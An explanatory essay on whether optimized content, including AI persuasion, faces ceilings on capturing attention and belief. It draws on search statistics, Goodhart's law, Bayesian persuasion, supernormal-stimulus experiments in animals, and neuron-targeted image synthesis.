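# Are there limits to how strongly optimized content can capture human attention and belief?

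## What a ceiling would look like, and the arithmetic of searching for better content

Optimized content is material that someone has selected or adjusted to draw a stronger response from an audience. An editor who tests five headlines and keeps the one with the most clicks is optimizing on a small scale. A video platform does something similar with millions of clips, a slot-machine maker tunes the rhythm of wins and losses, and an AI company can train a chatbot on records of which arguments changed people's minds. Companies usually measure attention by engagement, or how much people use a product, such as minutes watched, spins played or messages sent. Researchers who study belief measure the persuasive effect, which is the average shift in stated opinion or behaviour compared with a control group, usually in percentage points.

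Such tuning clearly works up to a point. Some animals respond more strongly to an exaggerated dummy, which biologists call a supernormal stimulus, than to the real thing. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that conversational AI changes more minds than champion debaters do. The effect of further tuning is much less clear. The response might keep rising, decline, or level off at a ceiling, a level that further optimization of the content does not exceed.

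People began to ask this with some urgency because of AI. In an October 2023 post, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman predicted that AI would be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (covered by Lee, 2023, in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*). Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, argues that AI could soon go well past the best human persuaders. Linch's examples are Bill Clinton in politics and Zhou Enlai in diplomacy, so the argument doesn't require AI to do anything like hypnotize people. Sceptics suspect that persuasion is more like tic-tac-toe, where players soon run out of ways to improve, than like chess. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts the laboratory results but finds almost no sign of them in elections or on social media.

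Altman returned to the subject in October 2025, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. He said someone had once warned him never to think he was immune to propaganda, because "they just haven't found the right thing for you yet." The host, the economist Tyler Cowen, answered that people had always seemed pretty hard to persuade. The warning implies that for any given person, some possible message would work, and persuaders only have to keep looking for it. Arithmetic partly determines how much they gain by looking longer.

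### Four response curves

A response curve shows how much a response changes as content gets stronger or better optimized. On a linear curve, each additional unit of effort adds the same amount to the response. On a logarithmic curve, multiplying effort by a given factor always adds the same amount. If going from 10 test versions to 100 adds two points, going from 100 to 1,000 adds another two. A curve with a ceiling rises and then flattens. An inverted U rises, peaks and falls, as when a little perfume attracts people but too much repels them.

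A ceiling is a limit that content can't exceed on any budget. Diminishing returns mean only that each equal step of extra effort adds less than the step before. A logarithmic curve has diminishing returns but never stops rising, so a persuader whose results follow one can keep improving them with a large enough budget.

Telling the shapes apart takes measurements over a wide range of effort. Suppose a team finds a persuasive effect of 2 points at one unit of effort and 4 points at ten units. All four curves can pass through those two measurements. At 20 units, the linear curve gives 6.2 points, the logarithmic one gives 4.6, and a curve that went flat at ten units still gives 4. With a margin of error of one point, the team could reject the straight line but would learn little else. At 100 units, the same three curves give 24, 6 and 4, and an inverted U that has already peaked gives less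 than 4. Measurements at one, ten and 100 units would therefore distinguish the curves better than a dozen closely spaced ones.

The shape of the curve also depends on what the horizontal axis measures. "Stronger" can refer to a property of the content, such as the size of an egg, or to the effort that went into finding it, such as the number of versions tried or the computing power spent on training. If each improvement in the content is harder to find than the last, the response can be linear in the property but show sharply diminishing returns to effort. Commercial data will rarely contain the falling side of an inverted U, because a company that sees engagement drop after a change reverses the change. Evidence of the decline mostly has to come from experimenters who are willing to go past the peak.

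### Where a limit could come from

A curve can flatten for at least four reasons, and a flat curve on its own does not reveal which one is at work.

The search may have run out of better content. A search through 500 advertisements can find only the best of those 500, however receptive the public is. A new medium or a better way of generating candidates would raise this limit.

Or the limit may lie in the receiver's senses and beliefs. Once light receptors saturate, a brighter lamp doesn't change the signal they send. Beliefs have a comparable limit, because a person with strong prior reasons for a view needs a lot of evidence to abandon it, and a person who is already certain cannot become more certain.

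The hours in a day also set a ceiling. Someone who is awake for 16 hours and already spends two of them on an app can increase that time at most eightfold, and work, meals and rival apps will limit the increase long before then. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that much of the difficulty of real-world AI persuasion comes from this limited attention. In Simon's view, being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and changing a view the person has already settled on (again a limit in the receiver) is harder still.

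The last possibility is that the measuring scale creates an apparent ceiling. Someone who rates their agreement at 85 out of 100 can go up by only 15 points, however much more convinced they become. Rankings can leave even less room. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings...*, cites an OpenAI test in which raters placed written arguments by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, at about the 78th percentile of human ones, and a covert experiment on Reddit in which the same model reached about the 98th. On that second ranking, even a superhuman persuader could score only about two percentiles higher.

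An experimenter can separate these possible limits by changing one thing at a time. If a new kind of content raises the response, the old content was the limit. If agreement has stopped rising but donations of real money still increase, the agreement scale was the limit. Paying people to spend extra time tests whether their available hours were the limit. If only changing the audience raises the response, the limit is probably in the receiver.

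### The best of n

The simplest way to optimize content is to make a number of candidates, measure the response to each and keep the best. Suppose their appeal follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which most candidates are close to average and very few are far from it. The winner's lead over the average can be expressed in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the candidates spread around their average. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an online collection of methods and code for this problem, gives the expected lead as 1.54 standard deviations for 10 candidates and 2.51 for 100. The lead is about 3.2 for 1,000 candidates, about 4.9 for a million and 6.45 for ten billion.

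These numbers grow so slowly because the upper tail of a bell curve thins out very fast. The share of candidates more than x standard deviations above average shrinks roughly as $e^{-x^2/2}$. The best of n candidates should sit near the point where that share has fallen to one in n. Solving $e^{-x^2/2} = 1/n$ gives

$$x = \sqrt{2 \ln n},$$

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula runs a little high (5.3 for a million, against a true 4.9), and in fact it is an upper bound. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) contains a proof of a few lines, which replaces the maximum with a sum. For any positive number δ, the exponential of δ times the largest value is at most the sum of the exponentials of δ times every value, and for standard normal candidates that sum averages $n e^{\delta^2/2}$. Taking logarithms and dividing by δ leaves an expected maximum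 of at most $\ln n/\delta + \delta/2$. The choice $\delta = \sqrt{2 \ln n}$ makes this as small as possible, and the result is the formula above.

Going from 10 candidates to 100 adds almost one standard deviation to the best candidate's lead over the average. Going from 100 to 1,000 adds about 0.7, and beyond a million each further tenfold increase adds only about 0.4. The returns are therefore somewhat worse than logarithmic, though this arithmetic puts no ceiling on the lead. Doubling the lead of the best of 100 takes about two million candidates.

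Real candidates tend to do worse than that, because they resemble one another. A thousand drafts from one language model have much in common, and if the common part is dull, all of them are dull. *The graph alignment problem* (2024) gives the formula for this loss. Search works only on the part of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) that the candidates do not share, so if they share a fraction c of it, the gain is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-c}$. If they share nine tenths, the factor is 0.32, and the best of a million drafts gains about 1.5 standard deviations, the same as the best of ten independent ones. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a mathematical paper on random walks, notes that when there are many candidates, independent ones give the highest expected maximum, so 3.2 and 4.9 are close to the largest gains a searcher can hope for while the bell curve holds.

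### Searching with an imperfect measure

So far we have assumed that the searcher can measure the true response to every candidate piece of content, which is seldom possible. A platform that wants viewers to be glad they stayed can only count the minutes they stayed, and a campaign that wants votes can only ask survey respondents how they feel. A measure used in place of the real target is called a proxy.

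Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true response, where 1 means they move in perfect step and 0 means they are unrelated. If both follow bell curves, a candidate that scores z standard deviations above average on the proxy has a true response that is, on average, r times z standard deviations above average. Searching by proxy therefore yields r times the gain of searching with a perfect measure. At a correlation of 0.5, the candidate that scores highest on the proxy out of a million has an expected true response 2.4 standard deviations above average, slightly less than the best of a hundred chosen with a perfect measure. Improving the proxy can take less effort than testing more candidates. With 1,000 candidates, raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 adds about as much as testing ten times as many.

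This bears on the warning about "the right thing for you". A persuader can try perhaps a few dozen messages on one person before that person stops listening. To search through a million, the persuader has to test them on somebody else or on a statistical model of the target, and the result depends on how closely the stand-in's reactions match the target's. Past a few thousand candidates, improving that match (r) helps more than testing more messages (n).

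### Heavy tails

All of this assumes that appeal follows a bell curve. If it follows some other distribution, the returns to search can be very different. The table below gives the best candidate's expected lead over the average, in standard deviations, for four cases.

| Candidates | Hard upper limit (uniform) | Normal | Exponential | Power law, exponent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
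| 100 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 6.5 | 14 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.7 | 4.9 | 13 | 155 |

In the uniform case, every level of appeal up to some maximum is equally common, and the search hits a ceiling almost at once. An exponential tail, which thins out more slowly than a bell curve's, gives logarithmic returns, with the best candidate's appeal rising by about 2.3 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in candidates. The exception that should worry a sceptic is the power law, which statisticians call heavy-tailed. The share of candidates with appeal above x then shrinks only as $x^{-a}$, for some exponent a. Setting this share equal to one in n shows that the best of n candidates has an appeal of about $n^{1/a}$. With an exponent of 3, searching a thousand times as many candidates makes the best one ten times as appealing, and the next thousandfold increase multiplies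 its appeal by ten again.

With ten candidates the four winners are almost level, so a small test gives very little evidence about which column applies. Popularity is also an unreliable guide, because a song with a billion plays may have gained most of them through sharing and have only an ordinary effect on any single listener. For one receiver the heavy tail has to end somewhere, because minutes watched per day cannot exceed 1,440 and a rating out of 100 cannot exceed 100. A power law could describe the early part of a search and then reach one of the other limits.

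Heavy tails in the proxy's error have the opposite effect, making a larger search more likely to select content because of that error. If a platform ranks videos by minutes played, a handful may have enormous totals because people fall asleep with them running. Such a video will rarely appear in a pool of twenty, but one will rank first in a pool of ten million.

This is a version of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the severity of the problem depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal weakens very slowly as the search intensifies, but if it follows a heavy-tailed power law, the correlation can turn negative. The paper also suggests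 that recommendation systems may be especially vulnerable, because feedback between an algorithm and its users could create heavy tails.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) tested this on synthetic data. Each candidate had a true value with a standard deviation of 2 and, in most versions, an error with a standard deviation of 1, so the combined score was ordinarily a good guide to the true value. The simulation picked the highest-scoring candidate from pools of between 1 and 65,536, and repeated this 100 times. With normally distributed error, the winner's true value rose steadily with pool size. With heavy-tailed error, it could fall back towards the average, and with the most extreme error distribution it never rose significantly above the average.

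*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes the effect of optimization by comparing the tails of the goal and the error. Optimization stays useful if the goal has the heavier tail. As the error's tail becomes heavier relative to the goal's, optimization becomes useless and then harmful. In the harmful case, the true response follows an inverted U, even though each viewer individually would have liked better content more. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs one exception to this pattern, in which the size of the error depends on the goal, and the goal collapses faster when the error's tail is lighter.

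### How far a rational listener can be moved

The search arithmetic concerns the sender, but there is also a limit on the receiver's side, which comes from economics. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked how far one person can influence another who reasons perfectly and knows exactly what the persuader is doing.

In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction from a judge who wants the right verdict. Both start with a prior of 30 percent that the defendant is guilty. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50 percent, so without any evidence the judge always acquits. If an investigation reveals the whole truth, the judge convicts only when the defendant is guilty, which is 30 percent of the time.

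The prosecutor can do better by choosing a less precise investigation. If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, the investigation that works best for the prosecutor returns "guilty" for all 30, and also for 30 of the 70 innocent defendants, chosen at random. The judge sees 60 "guilty" results and knows that half are wrong. At even odds the judge has no reason to prefer acquittal, and the model assumes that the judge convicts in a tie. The judge therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants, despite knowing that only 30 percent are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

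No design can produce convictions in more than 60 percent of cases. A listener who updates by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, can end up more or less convinced in any single case, but the average of the new beliefs over all cases must equal the prior, here 0.3. Each conviction requires a belief in guilt of at least 0.5. If a share q of cases ends in conviction, those cases contribute at least 0.5q to the average of 0.3, so q is at most 0.6. In general, for a prior p below the threshold t, the limit is p/t, however skilled the prosecutor is. A judge who insists on 90 percent certainty convicts in at most a third of cases, and a prior of 5 percent with the original threshold allows convictions in at most one case in ten.

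The prosecutor does need to know the judge's standard for convicting, however. Robertson studies a judge who gives more weight to a wrongful conviction than to a just verdict, and finds that the prosecutor gains even when the judge is extremely averse to that error, as long as the prosecutor does not underestimate the aversion. In the example, an investigation that brings the judge's belief in guilt to exactly 0.5 wins 60 convictions from a judge with a threshold of 0.5, but none from a judge with a threshold of 0.6. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies the related case in which the judge knows from experience how common guilt is, but the prosecutor does not.

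The bound rests on strong assumptions. The prosecutor and judge share a prior, the judge updates correctly and knows how the investigation works, and the prosecutor reports the result honestly. The prosecutor controls all the evidence and cannot pay or threaten the judge. The bound still holds if the prosecutor can lie, as real persuaders do. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender gains at least as much in their model as in any other communication game, including games with lying, because a judge who knows that the prosecutor may lie discounts what the prosecutor says.

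The ceiling protects a listener only as far as the listener understands how the persuader chose the message. If the prosecutor fabricates every result and the judge believes each one came from a perfect test, the judge convicts 100 percent of defendants.

An experimenter can test whether an audience comes close to this ideal by randomly assigning some persuaders to argue for a factual claim and others to argue against it, and telling the listeners about the assignment. Good Bayesian listeners should on average move towards the truth in both groups, because a weak case for a false claim is evidence against it. If listeners in each group instead move towards the side they heard, they are not discounting the arguments enough, and p/t no longer limits what a persuader can do with them.

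## Exaggerated signals in animals

Animal experiments are one of the few places to look for the point where a response to an exaggerated signal peaks and for what happens beyond it, because an experimenter loses nothing if a gull ignores a very large egg. From the 1930s, the Dutch zoologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues showed animals dummy parents, eggs and mates, changing one feature at a time. The dummy that drew the strongest response was often unlike anything in nature.

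### Gull chicks and the striped rod

A newly hatched herring gull begs by pecking at the red spot on its parent's yellow bill, and the parent regurgitates food. In 1950 Tinbergen and Perdeck reported that chicks peck even more at a long, thin red rod with three white bands near the tip, but they did not test the difference statistically. Ross-Smith did so with a closely related species in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (2009). In 30 seconds, 31 chicks from incubators that had never seen a parent pecked the rod an average of 21.7 times and a card model of an adult's head 17.1 times.

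Ross-Smith also looked for the best thickness, using painted knitting needles from 1 to 12 mm across and 54 chicks taken from nests. The thinnest needle drew 13.3 pecks. The count peaked at 18.6 for both the 3 mm and 4.5 mm needles, then fell to 16.1 at 10 mm and 15.7 at 12 mm. The best needles were at most about a quarter as thick as the card model's bill, which was 16.5 mm deep. Thinness helped only up to a point, perhaps because the chicks had trouble seeing or hitting the 1 mm needle.

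White bands on a strip of card drew more pecks from chicks, but adding more than three apparently had no further effect. When ten chicks could choose between a plain red strip and one with three bands, the banded strip got between 13.6 and 16.3 pecks, depending on the width of the bands, and the plain one got between 1 and 3. But when 46 chicks chose between a strip with three bands and one with bands along its whole length, they showed no consistent preference.

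Ross-Smith tested the rod's four features in two further experiments, with 22 chicks each. In the first, a model head had one of the features at a time. In the second, it had all but one. The numbers are average pecks in 30 seconds.

| Feature | Head with only this feature added | Head with the other three features |
|---|---|---|
| Thin bill | 10.5 | 22.3 |
| Long bill | 11.1 | 18.9 |
| Red bill | 13.9 | 17.6 |
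| White bands | 17.1 | 14.1 |
| *Ordinary head, for comparison* | 10.4 | 20.1 |
| *Striped rod, for comparison* | 20.9 | 22.0 |

In the first experiment, the effects of the features roughly added up. The four features separately gained a total of 10.95 pecks over the ordinary head, and the rod, which has all four, gained 10.5. In the second, most of the models scored close to the rod, and Ross-Smith concludes that chicks reach maximal stimulation once enough of the features are present. That can't be the whole explanation, because the ordinary head, which has none of them, also got 20.1 pecks, more than the head that lacked only the bands. Ross-Smith suggests that a run of highly attractive models had made the chicks peck more in general.

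The rod drew between 20.9 and 22 pecks from incubator-hatched chicks in all three experiments, while the ordinary head drew between 10.4 and 20.1. The rod's advantage was therefore 101 percent in one experiment, 27 percent in another and a statistically insignificant 9 percent in the third, so no single percentage describes how supernormal the rod is. Its steady score looks like a ceiling in the chicks' response, possibly set by how fast a day-old bird can peck.

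In Tinbergen's original data, from 1948, chicks pecked more at a black patch on the bill than at a red one, although writers often cite this famous experiment as proof that they prefer red. Tinbergen later blamed his procedure, because he had shown the red-patched model more often than the others, and he adjusted the figures without redoing the experiment. *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) reports a repeat of the experiment with replicas of his models. Chicks again did not peck most at the red-patched model when they saw it more often than the rest, but they did when they saw all the models equally often. This confirmed Tinbergen's explanation. The chicks had lost interest in the model they saw most, so repetition can weaken the response to even the best stimulus.

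The natural bills of gulls and terns don't draw the strongest possible response from their chicks. *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot on the parental bill* (Velando, Kim and Noguera, 2013) found that differences in spot size within the natural range strongly affect how hard chicks beg. *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura* (Cullen, 1964) found that chicks peck more at a red bill with a black tip than at a plain red one, although adults have plain red bills in the breeding season and black tips only in winter.

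### Bigger eggs

An incubating gull will roll a stray egg back into its nest. Gerard Baerends used this habit to find out what gulls look for in an egg, and took about two hundred decorated dummies to a colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. The dummies ranged from half to twice the normal length, so the largest had about eight times the volume of a real egg. Delius (1984), in a review of *The Herring Gull and its Egg*, the 1982 monograph on this work edited by Baerends and Drent, reports that gulls were more likely to retrieve larger dummies. The gulls also showed a weaker preference for eggs of normal size, which Baerends's group attributed to fear of the larger dummies.

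So the measured curve combines attraction and fear, both of which grow with egg size. If fear grew faster than attraction among still larger eggs, the curve would eventually turn down, even if attraction had no limit. The experiments didn't test eggs beyond twice the normal length, so they can't show whether this happens.

The gulls preferred green dummies, followed by brown, yellow, blue and red, although brown was close to the most common natural colour. The University of Groningen's museum page *Baerends' eggs* says that colour doesn't interest gulls, but the monograph's data contradict this. The gulls also liked dark speckles, and liked them more the smaller and more numerous they were. Each feature seemed to add separately to an egg's appeal. The gulls clearly preferred a green, densely speckled dummy 50% larger than a normal egg over real ones.

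Delius has some complaints about the method. Baerends's group chose each new pair of eggs based on the gull's last choice, and Delius saw a good deal of arbitrariness in the published test records. The standard dummies were supposed to imitate real eggs but were less effective, and the monograph does not adequately explain why. An exaggerated dummy therefore had to make up that deficit before it could become supernormal.

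### Faster wings and longer fish

Male silver-washed fritillaries, which are large orange butterflies, respond to the flashing of a female's wings. In his 1958 work, the German zoologist Magnus let males court a rotating striped cylinder. Each passing stripe produced one flash, so he could set the flash rate by changing the cylinder's speed. The males responded more strongly when the flashing was faster than a female can produce. Ross-Smith lists this work among the standard cases of supernormality.

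The butterflies respond more strongly to this kind of flicker as it gets faster, until it nears their flicker-fusion frequency, the rate at which the eye can no longer distinguish separate flashes. Beyond that rate the stripes blend into an even colour, and turning the cylinder faster doesn't increase the response. This is the clearest sensory limit among the classic cases. It is well above any flicker rate the butterflies encounter in nature, because a wing has too much inertia to beat that fast.

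The stickleback experiment used a much milder exaggeration. Female threespine sticklebacks follow a male that courts them by circling. An experimenter moved two dummy males of different sizes around on a carousel, the larger one 25 percent longer than the longest males in the population. The females divided their following between the two roughly in proportion to size, and the area each dummy presented to the eye best predicted the split.

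If this rule held at any size, a dummy 1.25 times as long as another of the same shape would have 1.56 times the area and get 61 percent of the following. A dummy twice as long would get 80 percent, and one three times as long would get 90 percent. This curve has to flatten whatever the fish find attractive, because a share can't exceed 100 percent. We also can't tell from the share whether a larger dummy makes a female follow more in total or only draws her away from the smaller one.

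### Why the best stimulus lies outside nature

Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, proposes that one-sided selection explains why gulls prefer oversized eggs. An undersized egg is less worth incubating, so selection works against gulls that prefer small ones. But no gull lays an egg of twice the normal length, so a preference for giant eggs has never put a gull at a disadvantage, and selection has not removed it. A simple rule such as "the bigger the better" works well for the eggs that gulls encounter.

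If this argument is right, a response should be strongest at some intermediate level of a signal where selection has acted against errors in both directions, and should keep increasing as the signal is exaggerated where selection has acted against errors in only one. Delius's interpretation of the egg data fits this reasonably well. The gulls' favourite combination of features doesn't match their own eggs, and herring gulls, unlike some other species, are under no pressure to recognize their eggs precisely. But Delius also found it surprising that such arbitrary preferences were so definite, and an absence of selection doesn't explain why gulls prefer green.

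The striped rod is harder to explain in this way because it may not be an exaggerated bill. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought it resembled the bill as seen from below by a chick crouching in the nest. Ross-Smith tested this with a model of the underside of the head, which drew no more pecks than the side view (16.2 against 17.1). Ross-Smith leans towards the idea that the rod looks like food. Young chicks eat reddish, segmented ragworms, and in an earlier experiment by other researchers, chicks that peeped at model heads pecked at rods almost in silence, as if they took them for something to eat. If that is right, the most famous supernormal stimulus works by triggering a second response, and how far it departs from a parent's bill is less relevant.

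Senders can benefit from signals weaker than the ones receivers would respond to most. Ross-Smith suggests that a bill with white bands might keep chicks pecking so hard that they wasted energy and failed to switch to the food. Natural signals can therefore draw much less response than receivers are capable of, and someone making dummies can get the rest with little effort. Early gains from exaggeration partly reflect this unused response, so they are a poor guide to how long the gains will last.

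### Preferences that come from learning

Animals can also learn to prefer exaggerated signals in a few days of training. If an experimenter rewards an animal for responding to one colour but not to a slightly redder one, in later tests the animal responds most strongly to a colour a little less red than the rewarded one. Psychologists call this peak shift. Ross-Smith notes that some researchers consider it essentially the same as supernormality.

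The usual account subtracts one generalization gradient from another. A generalization gradient is the curve of responses to stimuli that differ by varying amounts from the one used in training. Rewarded training produces a hump of attraction centred on the rewarded stimulus, and unrewarded training a hump of inhibition centred on the other. Take both as bell-shaped with the same width, and let x be the distance from the rewarded stimulus, measured in those widths. The net response is

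$$R(x) = e^{-x^2/2} - h\,e^{-(x+d)^2/2},$$

where d is the distance to the unrewarded stimulus on the other side and h is the strength of inhibition relative to attraction. With d = 1 and h = 0.5, the peak lies at about x = 0.29. The response there is only 6 percent stronger than at the rewarded stimulus itself, and at x = 2 it has fallen to less than a fifth of that level. On this model, exaggeration pays a little and then fails quickly.

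Responses to colour and pitch usually peak at some value and then fall off, but responses to magnitudes such as loudness can keep growing as the stimulus gets stronger. *Asymmetrical Generalization of Length in the Rat* (Kosaki and Pearce, 2015) describes rabbits that learned to blink at a weak tone and then blinked more strongly at louder ones. It also cites a count of 67 experiments from Pavlov's laboratory, with lights, whistles and bells, in which training generalized better from weak stimuli to strong ones than from strong to weak.

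Their own experiments extended this to length. Twenty-four rats learned to escape from a square pool by finding a platform hidden just under the water. A black panel on the wall marked the place, 50 cm wide for half the rats and 100 cm wide for the others. After ten training sessions, the researchers removed the platforms, put one panel of each width on opposite walls and recorded where the rats searched. The rats trained on the 50 cm panel spent more time near the 100 cm one, which they had never seen. Those trained on the 100 cm panel showed no reliable preference, spending 30.7 percent of their time near one panel and 28.1 percent near the other. Two further experiments, with panels of 25 and 50 cm and of 25 and 100 cm, pointed to the same asymmetry.

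Kosaki and Pearce consider three explanations, with different implications for longer panels. A larger stimulus may simply be more intense and strengthen any response, in which case the response should rise with length until the senses saturate. Or the animal may treat a long panel as a short one with extra parts. The response should then stay level because the familiar parts are still there, but this can't explain why the rats preferred the longer panel. Kosaki and Pearce favour the third explanation, that the rats learned to avoid bare walls and that this inhibition spreads more to a short panel than to a long one. This is close to peak shift, with "no panel" as the unrewarded stimulus. If attraction follows a bell-shaped curve, a long enough panel should then lose its appeal. The longest panel was four times the training width, on a wall 141 cm long, so the experiments could not test much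 greater lengths.

### Each added note counts for less

Even where more is always better, each equal increase is less noticeable than the last. According to Weber's law, the smallest change an animal or person can detect is a roughly constant fraction of the starting level. A person who can barely tell 100 grams from 105 will need about 50 grams more to notice a change in a kilogram.

The túngara frog of Central America is a good test case because parts of the male's call can be counted. He gives a whine, to which he can add short notes called chucks. Females prefer calls with more chucks. Ross-Smith mentions that females of a related species also prefer the added notes, although their own males never produce them. Female túngara frogs compare calls by the ratio of chucks, so each additional chuck gives a male less of an advantage over a rival. Going from one chuck to two doubles the count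 and is easy to notice, while going from five to six raises it by only a fifth.

If appeal depends on ratios, it grows with the logarithm of the number of notes, n, and has no ceiling. A limit appears once each note also does the male some harm. If he gains b ln n from calling and loses cn, he does best at n = b/c, because beyond that number another note loses him more than it gains. Frogs' losses include being caught by bats, which hunt by listening for the calls. A sender with no such losses would have no reason to stop. *Implications of insect responses to supernormal visual releasing stimuli in intersexual communication* (Kral, 2016) likewise describes a general tendency for animals to respond most to whatever they associate with the highest *relative* reward.

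### When the receiver can fight back

Plaster eggs don't harm gulls often enough for gulls to evolve a defence, but cuckoos harm their hosts often enough for the hosts to evolve one. A cuckoo chick in a reed warbler's nest begs with a call that sounds like a whole brood, and the warblers work harder to feed it. In an evolutionary model of such manipulation, the parasite's signal has to stay below a threshold, because a more exaggerated signal would reveal the chick as a parasite and the host would do better to reject it. The threshold depends on how widespread parasitism is.

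An extreme call is more likely to reveal a cuckoo chick when cuckoos are common, as Bayes's rule shows. Suppose a cuckoo chick is 20 times as likely as a host chick to make a certain extreme call. If one chick in a hundred is a cuckoo, a chick that makes this call still has an 83 percent chance of being the host's own, so throwing it out would usually be a mistake. If one in ten is a cuckoo, the chance that the caller is a cuckoo rises from 17 percent to 69 percent.

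This kind of ceiling takes time to form, since hosts have to evolve the ability to reject. Pest control shows what a sender can do before that happens. Tsetse flies, which carry sleeping sickness, fly to coloured cloth targets, and the prevailing view was that the cloth had to be blue. *Insect visual perception and pest control* (Santer and Allen, 2025) describes how researchers calculated the response of the fly's light receptors to many fabrics, compared those responses with the number of flies each fabric caught, and engineered a new colour to excite the same mechanism more strongly. The colour looks purple to people, and field tests confirmed that it attracts the flies effectively. Any limit that blue cloth had reached came from human guesses about colour, and researchers got past it by modelling the fly's eye.

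### How much carries over to people

Some of these mechanisms clearly operate in humans. Weber's law originally came from experiments on people. People also show the open-ended response to intensity. Kosaki and Pearce cite an experiment in which a tone signalled an electric shock, and in later tests, people's skin response to the tone rose with its loudness. Artists also exaggerate. Eyes and lips were larger and rounder in 776 artistic portraits than in photographs of people of the same sex and age. The same was true when 42 art students drew themselves, once with a mirror and once from memory. However, neither portrait finding provides a response curve, because both show how much artists chose to exaggerate, not how viewers would have reacted to more exaggeration.

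The idea of a fixed, inborn trigger carries over much less well. Tinbergen and the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz explained supernormal stimuli through an "innate releasing mechanism", a built-in filter that lets a specific stimulus trigger a specific action. Popular accounts of junk food and pornography as superstimuli still rely on this explanation, but researchers on animal behaviour have mostly abandoned it. According to Delius, Baerends's group had already considered and rejected it for gulls' eggs. Even those gulls came to prefer odd dummy eggs after being made to sit on them, as long as they had no strong conflicting spontaneous preference.

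Culture makes it even harder to apply these animal findings to people. Many things that move people, such as a national flag or a brand, do so only because people have learned what they stand for. People also design the stimuli, sell them, warn one another about them and get bored with them, all within a few years. Designers can try new versions much faster than evolution can, but audiences can also learn to distrust a trick without waiting for natural selection. The position of a peak in gull chicks therefore cannot be used to estimate where one would lie for people, although the reasons why a peak exists may be the same.

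The essay *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* argues that human willpower evolved to cope with ancestral temptations and may run out much faster against ones that hunter-gatherers never faced. This mismatch is plausible, but the idea that willpower drains with use has weaker support, because psychologists have had great trouble replicating the experiments behind it.

Overeating, the most popular human example, may not be a case of supernormal stimulation. People may eat too much sugary and fatty food because of how the body regulates appetite, not because they prefer food that is sweeter or fatter than anything in nature. Measuring how much people eat can't show which explanation is right. An experimenter would have to vary the sweetness while holding hunger constant, much as Ross-Smith varied the thickness of a needle, and see whether people keep choosing the sweeter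 version.

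## Images and sentences generated to drive brain activity and perception

Researchers designed the purple cloth for tsetse flies using a model of the fly's light receptors. Neuroscientists have since taken a similar approach with monkeys and people, using models that predict how part of the brain will respond to a picture or a sentence. A computer can score millions of candidates against such a model, so researchers can search far more thoroughly than they could with dummy eggs.

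The method has four steps. Researchers first record how a neuron or brain region responds to several hundred ordinary images or sentences, or more. They then fit a model to the recordings. The usual starting point is an artificial neural network that someone has already trained to recognize objects or predict text. For any input x, this network produces thousands of internal values, and a weighted sum of them serves as the predicted response:

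$$\hat r(x) = w_1 f_1(x) + w_2 f_2(x) + \dots + w_k f_k(x).$$

Here the f's are the internal values, and the researchers choose the weights w to match the recordings. The third step is to search for the x with the highest predicted response. They can rank a library of existing material, or start with one picture, calculate which small change would raise the prediction fastest, make that change and repeat. Finally, they test the highest-scoring items on a living brain, because the model only approximates the real response and a high score may come from an error in the model.

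### Single neurons in monkeys

In 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo of MIT generated abstract patterns to activate neurons in V4, a middle stage of the visual system, and recorded the neurons' responses to these patterns and to natural images. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* reports that the recordings came from three macaques. The natural images were 640 grey pictures of objects such as cars and faces, each on a random background. According to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, the patterns made the targeted neurons about 40 percent more active on average than natural images of the kind used in training did.

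The model was nearly 90 percent accurate at predicting responses to natural images but only about 54 percent accurate for the synthetic images the search produced. A more accurate model might have led to images that produced stronger responses, so the 40 percent gain is weak evidence of how strongly these neurons can respond.

Other researchers scored images by the neuron's actual response instead of using a model. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, used an image generator that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. They began with 40 random textures, showed each to a monkey for a tenth of a second, and counted the spikes (electrical pulses) from a site in the inferior temporal cortex, a later stage of vision. The program kept the ten lists whose pictures produced the most spikes and made 30 new ones by mixing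 and mutating the old, repeating the process for up to 250 rounds.

In 45 of 46 experiments on six monkeys, the response to the synthetic images changed significantly over the session, almost always increasing. In 25 experiments, the strongest responses to synthetic and natural images differed significantly, and the synthetic images produced the stronger response in 24 of them. The other 21 experiments showed no significant difference. At one site where natural images produced slightly stronger responses, the most effective were photographs of an animal-care worker in a protective mask and gown, whom the monkeys saw every day.

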